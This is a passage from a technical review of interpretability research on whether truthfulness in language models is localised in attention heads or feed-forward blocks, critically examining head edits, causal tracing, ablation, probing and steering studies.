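The vector d is the same for every input, but the number c · z varies. The weight change therefore has the same effect as adding a steering vector whose strength depends on what the heads computed.

So far d does not belong to any particular head. Wang and Veitch rewrite it as Qb, which loses nothing if Q is invertible, and divide b into one piece of 128 numbers for each head:

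Qz + (c · z)Qb = Σⱼ Qⱼ(zⱼ + (c · z)bⱼ)

This is ITI's formula with (c · z)bⱼ in place of the constant ασⱼθⱼ. Setting bⱼ to zero at all but the chosen heads confines the edit to those heads. Training sets the remaining parameters.

The edit is only partly confined to the head, because the restriction applies only to b, not to c. An edit "at one head" writes through that head alone, but its strength can depend on all 32 heads in the layer. Only 256 of its 4,224 trained numbers concern the head itself.

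### Sixteen random heads, then one

Trained edits at the 16 selected heads, 1.6 percent of the total, worked about as well as tuning every output projection. But trained edits at random heads were often just as effective, so the success at the selected heads isn't strong evidence for localisation. The original shift had worked badly at these same random heads.

Editing sixteen heads might give training enough freedom to produce any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch trained an edit at each of 24 single heads chosen at random. Five of these edits matched the full tuning, and none of the five heads had high probe accuracy. At that rate, edits at about 210 of the model's 1,024 heads would work as well, though with so small a sample the true number could be anywhere from about 70 to 430.

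The other 19 heads fell short, so the choice of head matters. The reason may be the head's layer or the directions in which it can write, or training may have gone badly at some heads. But the edit could succeed at a head without high probe accuracy.

A rough calculation suggests why editing an unrelated head can work. One head writes into a 128-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional stream. If that subspace had a random orientation, its closest vector to any given target direction would have a cosine of about √(128/4096), or 0.18, with it. The edit would have to be between five and six times as large as one made along the target to have the same effect in that direction, and most of it would point in other directions. Training can compensate by making the edit stronger and favoring side effects that do little harm. Consistent with this, Wang and Veitch found that edits at fewer heads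 needed higher learning rates, 20 times higher for one head than for all of them.

The selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities of listed answers and involve no writing, but it was smaller than under the original shift. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may be special for what the model "knows", though not for what it writes, and they caution that this isn't rigorous evidence either. The advantage may instead arise because the probes picked these heads for separating the benchmark's listed answers, and the multiple-choice test scores answers of the same kind.

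*LOFIT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) provides a partial check on other models. It also trained edits at selected and random heads, but with a different preference method. Its edit is a constant vector at each head, so it can't depend on the rest of the layer. The paper compared random heads, heads chosen by ITI's probes, heads from the layers with the best probes, and heads chosen by its own method. That method first trains a scaling factor for every head, then keeps the heads whose factors change most. The table gives the percentage of TruthfulQA questions on which the model scored the best true answer above all the false ones.

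| Model | No edit | Random heads | Heads with best probes | Heads from best-probed layers | LoFiT's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 31.5 | 55.2 | 56.7 | 46.7 | 60.5 |
| Llama 2-7B | 28.4 | 46.6 | 57.1 | 52.6 | 58.1 |
| Llama 2-13B | 29.1 | 54.3 | 56.5 | 31.5 | 56.7 |

Editing random heads achieved more than 90 percent of the gain from editing probe-selected heads on Gemma-7B and Llama 2-13B, but only 63 percent on Llama 2-7B. These results agree with the slight multiple-choice advantage of probe-selected heads on Alpaca, though the advantage on Llama 2-7B is more than slight. A trained edit does not work everywhere, since editing heads from the best-probed layers of Llama 2-13B gained barely two points. Yin and colleagues did not test random heads on written answers, where Wang and Veitch found no advantage for probe-selected heads.

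### What a successful edit proves

An edit's success is evidence for a location only if edits elsewhere would be less likely to succeed. In terms of odds,

odds(located here | success) = odds(located here) × P(success | located here) / P(success | not located here)

For sets of 16 heads, the last fraction is close to 1, so a successful edit is almost no evidence that the set contains the right heads. Success at a single head is a little more informative. If the edit succeeds at about 5 in 24 unrelated heads, the fraction is at most 4.8. A success would then raise the probability that one particular head out of 1,024 is the right one from 1 in 1,024 to at most about 1 in 214.

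Wang and Veitch conclude that successful edits by themselves provide little or no evidence about location, which seems right. They also say that, on the narrowest reading of their results, truthfulness does not appear to be localisable. Even this reading goes further than the experiment supports. A trained edit can insert a behaviour at a place that had no part in it before, so the experiment measures what a head can be made to do. Truthful answers in the unedited model could still depend mostly on a few heads, even if the edit also works at random heads.

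Their argument is stronger against monitoring a model through a few heads. If changing an unrelated head can alter how truthful the model is, someone watching only the selected heads may miss the change.

The evidence about written answers also comes from one model and one benchmark. Wang and Veitch trained on 6,560 answer pairs from TruthfulQA and tested on other questions from the same set, where the true answers often correct a popular misconception. A model might learn to write in that style without becoming more truthful in general, and a style may be especially easy to insert at any place in the model.

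A stricter test uses only values that the model produces by itself. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, take an input x₁ that shows a behaviour and a matched input x₀ that does not. They swap the values Z₁ and Z₀ that some part of the model takes on the two, and measure the behaviour Y, averaged over many pairs:

installation = [Y(x₀, Z₁) − Y(x₀, Z₀)] / [Y(x₁, Z₁) − Y(x₀, Z₀)]

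removal = [Y(x₁, Z₁) − Y(x₁, Z₀)] / [Y(x₁, Z₁) − Y(x₀, Z₀)]

Installation measures how much of the natural difference the part can produce, and removal measures how much of that difference disappears without the part's usual value. The two results can differ, as they did for a direction that separates known from unknown entities. Installation had a strong effect and removal a weak one in Llama 3.1 8B, while the reverse was true in Gemma 2 2B. Redundancy may explain why installation is strong when removal is weak, and it can also hide a part's role in ablation.

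Ordinary steering can move activations far from their natural values. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) reports steering a Qwen model to put verbs into the past tense and a Llama model to translate into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical natural change at the steered layer for Qwen, and 26 times as long for Llama. Copying in the natural activation at that layer alone had less than 2 percent of the effect of copying in the natural activations at that layer and every later one.

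The same researchers also describe an edit that does reveal something about the computation. They trained a model to track a changing state in a puzzle, then altered the state inside the model without changing the written text. The model applied the next move to the altered state 80 percent of the time in one version of the puzzle and 91 percent in another. This edit is convincing because the puzzle's rules determine in advance what should follow from it, whereas a shift towards truthful answers can't be checked against a comparably specific prediction.

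### Tracing facts and editing them

Earlier work had already found the same gap between locating something and changing it in feed-forward blocks. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. The researchers located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Tracing adds noise to the words that name the subject, which makes the right answer less probable, and then restores the feed-forward outputs of a few neighbouring layers from a clean run. The more of the right answer's probability returns, the more information about the fact those layers are taken to carry.

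They then used ROME, a method that changes the W_down matrix of one feed-forward block, to make the model state a falsehood, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. If a fact is stored where tracing finds it, ROME should work best there. But the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent.

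These percentages exaggerate the contrast because ROME's average success was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the finding holds beyond ROME. Across four editing methods and five versions of the task, including erasing and strengthening a fact, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

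Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers supply. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They do not reject tracing. In their view, tracing shows where information passes through the model, while editing shows where one can best change it.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) partly changes this picture by testing models that fill in masked words in several steps instead of writing from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA, tracing results and editing success rose and fell together across layers, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because editing kept working in later layers where tracing found little. Two other ways of locating facts agreed closely with tracing in both models, so a faulty tracing method is unlikely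 to explain the result for Dream. However, Park and Jo compared averages over many facts, whereas Hase and colleagues compared individual facts. Tracing could identify a generally good region and still fail to predict which layer to edit for a particular fact.

Knowing the best layer for each fact may not help much. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) found that one fixed layer usually did nearly as well as the best layer for each fact. On the data set where the fixed layer did worst, it scored 0.83 in GPT-2 XL and 0.85 in Gemma3-12B, compared with 0.69 and 0.68 when tracing chose the layer. Tracing can also be unstable. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), it placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the wording of the prompt. Noise may therefore explain some of the missing correlation for single facts.

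There is also direct evidence that edits can work through a mechanism of their own. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that edits to very different facts all produced unusually strong attention in late layers. The researchers trained a mask over the model's weights that removes this attention and reverses the edits. When the mask was in place during editing, the edits' success rate dropped from 98 to 38 percent.

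Edits at random locations do not always work as well as edits at selected ones. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) edits facts through small sets of neurons, and the edits were less successful when random neurons replaced the selected ones. Where an edit works may depend on the size of the unit and the editing method, which is a reason to run the random control each time.

### Removing the right head

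Ablation avoids the problem of inserted behaviour because it only removes something, but it has to remove the right thing. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code that was supposed to switch off single heads in GPT-2 small. For each head, the code set one slice of the attention block's output to zero. The output projection has already mixed the heads by then, so a slice doesn't correspond to a single head. The slices that Choi and colleagues apparently scored have the same problem. Removing head j means setting zⱼ to zero before the projection.

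The mistake produced results almost unrelated to the correct ones. Huang gave the model four words followed by the first three again, and measured how much each ablation lowered the log-probability of the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the results of the faulty and correct methods had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001.

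With the correct method, Huang chose the top five heads on half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of five heads lowered it as much as the selected five. Some heads therefore matter much more than others for this task.

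Whether these heads matter specifically for copying is less clear. Huang also tested them on arithmetic, which GPT-2 small always gets wrong, so further damage could appear only in the log-probability. The selected heads affected copying more than arithmetic, but random heads showed as large a difference often enough to leave doubt (p = 0.078), and the evidence was weaker still in a larger rerun (p = 0.274). Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where an ablation may disrupt almost anything the model does later. Huang also removed only one head at a time, which can miss the effects of redundant heads.

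## Attention or feed-forward blocks: measurements that disagree

Most experiments on attention heads did not test feed-forward blocks, so they cannot show which matters more for truthfulness. Five studies measured both. Two found that a truthfulness signal is about equally easy to read from either kind of block, two found that feed-forward blocks contribute most of the signal, and one found that editing attention blocks works better than editing feed-forward blocks. The studies also define truthfulness differently and measure different things, which may explain much of the disagreement.

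### Reading the signal from each block

In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) trained a separate probe on the output of every attention block and every feed-forward block in Llama-2-13B. Each probe predicted whether the model's output was faithful to a text it had been given. The model summarised news articles, continued conversations using a given sentence of background knowledge, and described restaurants from lists of attributes. Annotators marked the unsupported words in more than 10,000 of its responses.

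The feed-forward probes did slightly better than the attention probes and peaked slightly deeper in the model. When the researchers combined all the probes of each kind into a single classifier, the feed-forward lead was small but statistically significant. The order of the blocks could explain this lead, since each feed-forward block's input already includes what the preceding attention block added.

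Probes could also detect the signal almost everywhere, reaching 95 percent of their best performance as early as layer 4. Compared with the best single block, combining the probes from all blocks raised the F1 score only from 0.73 to 0.75 on news summaries, from 0.93 to 0.94 on conversations and from 0.89 to 0.90 on restaurants. Because the signal is repeated across so many blocks, a probe's success at one block is weak evidence of where the signal arises. The probes did not transfer well between tasks, and CH-Wang and colleagues leave open whether a consistent hallucination signal exists.

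Zhang, Yu and Feng (2024), in *TruthX*, probed attention and feed-forward blocks on TruthfulQA and found similar probe accuracy for both, peaking at about 90 percent in layers 10 to 20. They then edited the blocks' outputs, making theirs the first of the five studies to intervene on both kinds.

Their method trains a small network that turns a block's output x into two shorter vectors, s for meaning and t for truthfulness, and then rebuilds x from them. It uses only tokens that occur in both a true and a false answer to the same question, so that differences in wording interfere less. Training pushes the t vectors of true and false answers apart. The vector δ runs from the average t for false answers to the average t for true ones, and the edit is

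x ← x + α[D(s, t + δ) − D(s, t − δ)]

where D is the part of the network that rebuilds x, and α is the strength. Unlike ITI's constant shift, this one depends on the input.

Applying the edit to the 10 blocks out of 64 with the best probe accuracy raised the combined score for truth and informativeness of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 31.9 to 65.5 percent. In the same comparison, ITI scored 32.4 percent and Truth Forest, which also steers attention heads, scored 54.6 percent. Zhang, Yu and Feng attribute part of this lead to including the feed-forward blocks, but their ablation study doesn't test that, because every version edits both kinds of block. The study instead removes parts of the small network or of its training, and each removal lowers multiple-choice accuracy by 9 to 20 points.

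In a separate experiment, they edited one block at a time. Middle layers gave the largest gains, but the paper doesn't distinguish between attention and feed-forward blocks in that result. Editing only the block with the highest probe accuracy raised the combined score to 35.7 percent, while editing five blocks raised it to 62.7 percent, so most of the effect requires editing several blocks. Random directions in the truthfulness space hardly changed multiple-choice accuracy, and reversing δ cut it from 34.6 to 15.5 percent. Like ITI's controls, these results support the choice of direction but don't test the choice of blocks.

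### Attributing a score to heads and feed-forward blocks

A probe on a block's output shows that the signal is present there, not how much of it the block adds. O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, measured contributions instead. They too studied fidelity to a supplied text, but with an observer model. Gemma-2-9B read a source text and a continuation that another model had written, and a linear probe on its residual stream scored whether the last sentence was unsupported. For each head and each feed-forward block, they calculated

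contribution = g · u

where u is the part's output and g is the gradient of the probe's score, meaning the rate at which the score changes as the stream changes at that point. Making u 1 percent larger would change the score by about 1 percent of g · u. The gradient includes effects that pass through later layers on the way to the probe, which a plain projection leaves out.

With the probe at layer 10, the attention heads' contributions fluctuated around zero, and the top-ranked heads differed between data sets. Among the feed-forward blocks, those in layers 7 and 8 raised the probe's score, the one in layer 9 lowered it strongly, and the rest contributed almost nothing. This pattern held on two sets of news summaries and on a set of short stories with contradictory endings. The paper calls this late-layer activity, but Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers, so these blocks are late only relative to the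 probe. A probe placed deeper might identify different blocks.

The comparison is also between whole feed-forward blocks and single heads, whose small contributions might add up to something larger. A more serious problem is that O'Neill and colleagues averaged over the 100 texts with the highest hallucination scores in each data set, without subtracting the average for faithful texts. A block that adds the same vector to every text would get a large contribution even though it doesn't help distinguish hallucinated texts from faithful ones. Its contribution would also be stable across data sets, which they take as a sign of a real circuit.

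They also steered Gemma-2-2B along a probe direction while it summarised news. The hallucination rate was 86 percent with the strongest push in one direction and 35 percent with the strongest push in the other. But in the second case the repetition rate was 84 percent, and a repetitive summary makes few new claims that could be wrong. When the researchers ran the Gemma-2-9B probe over a million passages of ordinary text, the lowest-scoring passages were also repetitive, so the probe direction may partly track repetition. They steered the residual stream, so the experiment does not test either attention or feed-forward blocks.

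### Invented entities in Gemma 2-2B-it

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) also found that feed-forward blocks contribute most, but they studied a different property, whether an entity exists. They tested Gemma 2-2B-it, a model with 26 layers, on 50 questions about invented entities, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. The model made up answers to about 70 percent of the first group, even though the two groups were easy to tell apart from its activations. The table lists their detectors in order of depth.

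| Detector | Where | Invented against real entities |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the name's input vector | Before the first layer | 83% accuracy |
| Linear probe on the residual stream | Layer 5 onwards | AUC 1.000 |
| One attention head | Layer 9 | AUC 1.000 |
| One neuron | Layer 15 | 88% accuracy |
| One learned feature | Layer 22 | Active on 88% of invented, 0% of real |
| Uncertainty of the predicted next token | Layer 25 | AUC 0.913 |

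Detection worked at every granularity, but the table can't be used to rank the units, because a classifier can choose the best of many directions in a head's output but gets only one number from a neuron. The top row also suggests that the task is easy, since a property of the name's input vector gives 83 percent accuracy before any block has run, probably because invented names consist of unusual pieces. Galeone and colleagues reply that the same head also separates obscure real entities from common ones, with an AUC of 0.993. This is evidence against the head detecting odd-looking names, though it could still be detecting rare ones.

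To divide the signal between blocks, the researchers measured it along a direction in the residual stream that they derived from the model's output matrix, which has one row per token. Moving the stream along a row makes that token more probable. Their detection direction is the average row for five cautious openings ("I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It", "This") minus the average row for five confident ones ("The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo", "1"). At layer 25, the last, the stream for invented entities lay 49.8 units further along this direction than the stream for real ones. Feed-forward blocks contributed 42.3 units of this gap and attention blocks 7.5.

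This is a form of direct logit attribution. It measures which blocks push the model towards opening with "Unfortunately" rather than "The", and these may not be the blocks that detect that Norlandia doesn't exist. The layer results fit with this, since the probe already separates the entities perfectly at layer 5, while nearly all of the feed-forward share arises in layers 18 to 25, which add about 5 to 7 units each. Before instruction tuning, the gap had the opposite sign, at −23.2, so the measurement depends heavily on how the model was trained to begin its answers.

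Another figure in the paper is hard to reconcile with this breakdown. When the researchers tried to use one feed-forward block's output to control attention in later layers, they found a gap of only about 0.01 at any single layer, and they say the large gap appears only when the layers are summed. But 26 gaps of 0.01 add up to 0.26, not 42.3. One measurement may have been taken before the normalisation that Gemma 2 applies to each block's output, and the other after it.

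The paper also reports a causal test that set the attention blocks' outputs to zero over a range of layers. Zeroing attention from layer 17 to the end raised refusals on invented entities from 60 to 75 percent and lowered correct answers on real ones from 100 to 95 percent. The 60 percent baseline suggests that the test used the same set of 20 invented and 20 real entities as elsewhere in the paper. If so, refusals rose by three questions and correct answers fell by one, which is too little to show that removing attention makes the model more honest.

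Zeroing attention from layer 13 onward left 5 percent refusals and no correct answers. The model therefore needs attention in layers 13 to 16, perhaps to carry information about the name to the last token, which would leave less for later attention to do. The experiment did not zero the feed-forward blocks in the same way, so it does not show that the model needs them more than attention.

### Detectors that fail to steer

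Most attempts to change the model's behaviour through these detectors failed. Amplifying the learned feature up to 50 times produced no extra refusals and spoiled two correct answers about real entities. Removing the 500 neurons in layer 15 that best separated the groups had no effect. Adding the difference between the two groups' average activations, a direction that detects invented entities perfectly, made the model refuse less often. But adding the detection direction built from opening words, at layers 20 to 25, cut made-up answers from about 70 to about 40 percent, with no refusals on the 50 real questions.

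The paper also briefly reports that ablating certain attention heads increased fabrication. Path patching, a form of activation patching that follows particular routes between parts of the model, had identified these heads as carrying information about whether an entity is known. Galeone and colleagues take the result as more evidence that detecting and controlling are separate. However, it fits a causal role for the heads at least as well, because if the model uses their signal when it refuses, losing that signal should produce more made-up answers.

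They describe the gap between detection and control as an angle. For steering, they build a refusal direction from the rows for "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I", minus the rows for "The", "Yes", "is" and "It". Its cosine with the detection direction is 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees, where 0 degrees would mean that detection and steering use the same direction. With the activation-based detector, the cosine is −0.06. For comparison, two random directions in a stream of 2,304 numbers typically have a cosine with an absolute value of about 0.02. The cosine between the two directions built from words was between 0.12 and 0.20 in all four instruction-tuned models tested, and in Gemma 2-2B it was almost the same before and after instruction tuning.

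This regularity may come from the word lists. Both directions favour "I" and disfavour "The", while "It" is on the favoured side of one and the disfavoured side of the other. If the rows were equally long and otherwise unrelated, the overlap alone would give

cos = (1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20) / √(2/5 × 1/2) ≈ 0.11

This is nearly all of the value for Gemma. The researchers used the same lists for every model, so similar cosines across models are weak evidence of a common geometry.

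They warn that the angle between the detecting and steering directions does not predict whether steering will work. Llama-3.2-1B has a cosine of 0.20 between the two, yet it refuses every question about an invented entity. Two good detectors can also be nearly perpendicular to each other. Their comparison case is output format, where one direction detects whether Gemma will wrap its JSON output in code markers, and adding that direction removes the markers. The alignment is perfect because the same vector is used for both. A format detector built from activations is nearly perpendicular to that vector, as in the case of invented entities. They suggest testing instead whether the steering direction also detects. The format direction does so almost perfectly, while the refusal direction separates invented from real entities with an AUC of only about 0.7.

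They improved steering by rotating the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. On new questions, refusals rose from 40 to 73 percent for obviously invented names and from 13 to 60 percent for plausible inventions, with one wrong refusal among 55 real questions. It is unclear how much the rotation itself helped, because in the trial used to choose the angle, refusals were 85 percent with the unrotated direction and 90 percent with the rotated one, a difference of one question in 20.

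### Edits that work mainly through attention

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, reached the opposite verdict on the same Gemma model and on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They count a model as truthful on a TruthfulQA question if it gives the true answer a higher probability than a plausible false one. Their method changes the weights of individual heads and neurons. For each block, they first compute v, the difference between its average output when the model writes truthful answers and when it writes hallucinated ones. For each head or neuron in the block, they then replace its output weights W with

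W + λv̂k̂ᵀ

Here v̂ is v scaled to length 1, and k̂ is a direction in the part's input, chosen so that the edit acts most on inputs where the part already writes strongly along v. The strength λ depends on a score

g = cos(v, Wμ)

where μ is the average input. A positive score means that the part's average output points towards the truthful side, and a negative one that it points away. The size of the edit is

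|λ| = max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

and λ has the same sign as g. Parts whose score is no larger than ρα stay unchanged. The researchers choose one ρ for heads and another for neurons, and a smaller ρ allows more and larger edits.

In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the edits raised truthfulness from 40.3 to 53.1 percent and lowered average accuracy on three unrelated tests from 65.8 to 62.7 percent. The best edits were concentrated in a few heads. When the researchers edited only heads or only neurons, the neuron edits gave much smaller gains, with a similar loss of other abilities. Neuron edits had so little effect in Gemma that the researchers dropped them from the final search for that model, but they kept both kinds for Llama.

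Because g is a cosine, it ignores how much a part contributes, so a head with a tiny output can get the same score as one with a huge output. This is the reverse of what Galeone and colleagues measured. When Sun and colleagues included size in Gemma, truthfulness rose slightly, from 57.0 to 58.7 percent, but average accuracy on the other tests fell from 44.4 to 2.0 percent. They explain that layers with large activations then dominate the edit. The parts that contribute most along a direction can therefore be poor places to edit it.

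The scoring rule may also put neurons at a disadvantage. A neuron can write only along its fixed value vector, which will usually have a small cosine with any given v, whereas a head can write in many directions. The comparison uses the same threshold α for both, and a value that suits heads may leave most neurons untouched. When the method was used to shorten a model's reasoning, it did work mainly through neurons, but with a much lower α.

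The truthfulness score can also be misleading. One variant of the method spread its edits densely over Llama-3-8B-Instruct and reduced its accuracy on all three other tests to zero. This broken model still preferred the true answer on 58.0 percent of the TruthfulQA questions, more than the original model or the successfully edited one. Because the false answers are common misconceptions, a model can score higher just by getting worse at reproducing what people say. The main edit did far less damage, but some of its gain could have the same cause. None of the paper's five variants applies the edits to random heads instead, the control that undermined ITI's evidence that truthfulness is located in particular heads.

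### How the results could fit together

The verdicts line up with the measures. Probes find little difference, contributions favour feed-forward blocks, and the one comparison of edits favours attention.

| Study | What counts as truthful | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Fidelity to a supplied text | Probe on each block's output | Feed-forward slightly ahead |
| *TruthX* | True rather than false answers in TruthfulQA | Probe on each block's output | Comparable |
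| O'Neill and colleagues | Fidelity to a supplied text | Contribution to a probe's score | Feed-forward |
| Galeone and colleagues | Whether an entity exists | Contribution along an output-word direction | Feed-forward, 42.3 against 7.5 |
| Sun and colleagues | Preference for true answers in TruthfulQA | Effect of editing weights | Attention |

All of these results could hold in a single model. Suppose the output of one early head differs by 1 unit between real and invented names, and eight later feed-forward blocks turn this difference into a preference of 40 units for certain opening words. Probes would work on the head and on most blocks after it. A breakdown along the output-word direction would attribute nearly all of the preference to the feed-forward blocks. Yet removing the head would eliminate the preference, while removing any one of the eight blocks would reduce it by only about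 an eighth. The findings in Gemma 2-2B-it resemble this sketch. A head at layer 9 separates the entities, and feed-forward contributions are spread over layers 18 to 25, but no experiment has traced the path between them.

The choice of measure may not fully explain the disagreement, because studies that use different measures also test different properties. Sun and colleagues compared heads with neurons using only TruthfulQA, while neither study that credits feed-forward blocks with most of the signal used it. Interventions do not always favour attention either, since Huan and colleagues disrupted instructed lying by zeroing early feed-forward blocks.

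The two explanations could be tested against each other in Gemma 2-2B-it, since Sun and colleagues have already computed v for each of its blocks. The length of v shows how much a block's output differs between truthful and hallucinated answers, and their score divides that length out. If the feed-forward vectors were longer, the blocks that contribute most would differ from the most editable ones, even for the same property in the same model. If the attention vectors were longer, the property would be the more likely explanation. Vicidomini measured contributions for true and false statements in fourteen models but did not edit the blocks.

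## One truth direction followed through fourteen models

Vicidomini compared attention and feed-forward blocks in fourteen open models from six families, each with about 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The models read sentences labeled true or false and did not have to answer anything. Vicidomini planned to find one direction in the residual stream that separates true from false sentences, then measure what each block adds along it, layer by layer. Vicidomini wrote down several predictions before the runs and reports the ones that failed.

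### Sentence pairs that end in a period

The main data set is CounterFact, a collection of factual prompts, each with a true and a false ending. Vicidomini turned 250 prompts into minimal pairs, sentences that differ only in the ending, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is French." and the same sentence with "English". When given 200 of the prompts to complete, the models produced the true ending for 26 to 42 percent. This is a lower bound on what they know, because only matching strings counted, but many labels may still rest on facts that the model never learned.

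Vicidomini reads the activations at the period that ends each sentence. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) had chosen the same position for their probes, based on patching experiments that located where LLaMA-13B holds information about whether a statement is true.

Measuring at the period also makes the comparison cleaner, because both sentences start from the same vector there and any difference must come from earlier tokens. At the last word, the activations would differ just because "French" and "English" are different words. However, only attention can bring the difference to the period, where the feed-forward blocks can then transform it, so this set-up favours attention. A measurement at the last word might rank the blocks differently.

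The choice of position also changes the direction. When Vicidomini left out the period, the fitted direction had a cosine similarity of 0.474 with the original, an angle of about 62 degrees.

Periods also carry different amounts of information in different models. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) tested this by zeroing tokens at one layer at a time while a model answered questions. In the later layers of GPT-2, performance stayed high if only the periods and question marks remained, and it collapsed without them. In Gemma, these tokens were sufficient at three layers, but they were not both sufficient and necessary at any layer.

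### A direction from pair differences

For pair i, let dᵢ be the activation on the true sentence minus the activation on the false one, both at the same layer. Vicidomini's truth direction is the vector v of length 1 that maximises

Σᵢ (v · dᵢ)²

A singular value decomposition, a standard method for splitting a matrix into its main directions of variation, returns this vector directly, without training. Because of the square, swapping the two sentences in a pair doesn't change the result. The method requires paired sentences, but it uses information about which sentence is true only at the end, to choose the sign that sets which end of the direction counts as true.

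Vicidomini fitted v on some pairs and measured AUC on others. The peak layer is the one where the stream's AUC is highest, and it lies 36 to 63 percent of the way through the model, depending on the model. Because choosing the best of many layers inflates the AUC, Vicidomini judged the peak value using the label-swapping test that put chance at 0.588. With 100 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or 0.0099. Many of the study's results have this value, meaning no shuffle did as well as the real labels.

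In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the direction reached an AUC of 0.938 on a curated set of simple facts and 0.792 on CounterFact. Using its readings from every layer instead of only the best layer changed the AUC by less than 0.02. Vicidomini concludes that truth is essentially one-dimensional for facts a model knows.

That conclusion seems to conflict with Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, who found that truth takes up two dimensions once the data include negated sentences. They approximate the activation for a statement as

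a = μ + τt_G + τpt_P

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUC of 0.98. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points towards truth for affirmative statements and towards falsehood for negated ones.

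The two results are compatible. CounterFact's sentences are affirmative, so p is always +1, the formula becomes μ + τ(t_G + t_P), and one direction is enough. Vicidomini's method presumably finds the direction t_G + t_P. On negated sentences the two parts of this sum have opposing effects, so the direction followed through the fourteen models may not be a truth direction for sentences containing "not".

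The balance between the general and polarity-sensitive truth directions also changes with depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, Poulis and colleagues found that the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance at layer 7, and the general direction about 0.1. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had used, each explained about 0.33, and after that the general direction explained more. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional picture as a transitional stage. A direction fitted at one layer may be a poor match for the truth signal a few layers later.

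### Attention's contribution is easier to read than the stream

At each model's peak layer, Vicidomini fitted a separate direction to the residual stream, the attention block's contribution and the feed-forward block's contribution. The table gives each direction's AUC on held-out CounterFact pairs. The last column gives the AUC of an ordinary trained probe on the residual stream.

| Model | Stream | Attention | Feed-forward | Trained probe on the stream |
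|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.700 | 0.785 | 0.742 | 0.762 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.792 | 0.845 | 0.734 | 0.854 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.829 | 0.868 | 0.848 | 0.882 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.792 | 0.850 | 0.827 | 0.848 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.842 | 0.865 | 0.859 | 0.883 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.776 | 0.895 | 0.815 | 0.875 |
| Gemma-2-2b-it | 0.876 | 0.898 | 0.882 | 0.883 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.690 | 0.821 | 0.772 | 0.831 |
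| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.787 | 0.887 | 0.814 | 0.903 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.752 | 0.849 | 0.770 | 0.831 |
| Granite-1b-a400m | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.788 | 0.806 |
| Granite-3b-a800m | 0.684 | 0.822 | 0.685 | 0.832 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.612 | 0.674 | 0.613 | 0.644 |
| Phi-2 | 0.691 | 0.822 | 0.716 | 0.759 |

Attention scores higher than the feed-forward block in all fourteen models, by between 0.006 and 0.137. Vicidomini counts a difference between blocks as real only if it exceeds 0.03 and is more than twice the standard deviation over repeated splits of the data. Four of the leads are below 0.03. The sampling error of a single AUC from 250 pairs is about 0.022, so the small leads are uncertain, though attention is ahead in every one.

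At the peak layer, attention's contribution also beats the stream in every model, even though that layer is defined as the one where the stream does best. This can happen because the stream combines attention's contribution with everything that earlier layers and the feed-forward block add, and most of what they add varies from sentence to sentence for reasons unrelated to truth.

A rough calculation for Gemma-2-2b shows the effect. If the scores of true and false sentences follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.895 means the two averages are 1.77 standard deviations apart. Suppose we add a second quantity that is unrelated to truth and whose standard deviation is 1.3 times as large. The distance between the averages stays the same, but the combined spread is √(1 + 1.3²), or 1.64, times as large. The AUC drops to about 0.78, the value Vicidomini measured for the stream, even though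 the whole truth signal is still present.

The fitting method is especially prone to this problem because it uses differences within pairs, which cancel out everything the two sentences share. The AUC also compares true sentences with false ones about other subjects, where that variation no longer cancels out.

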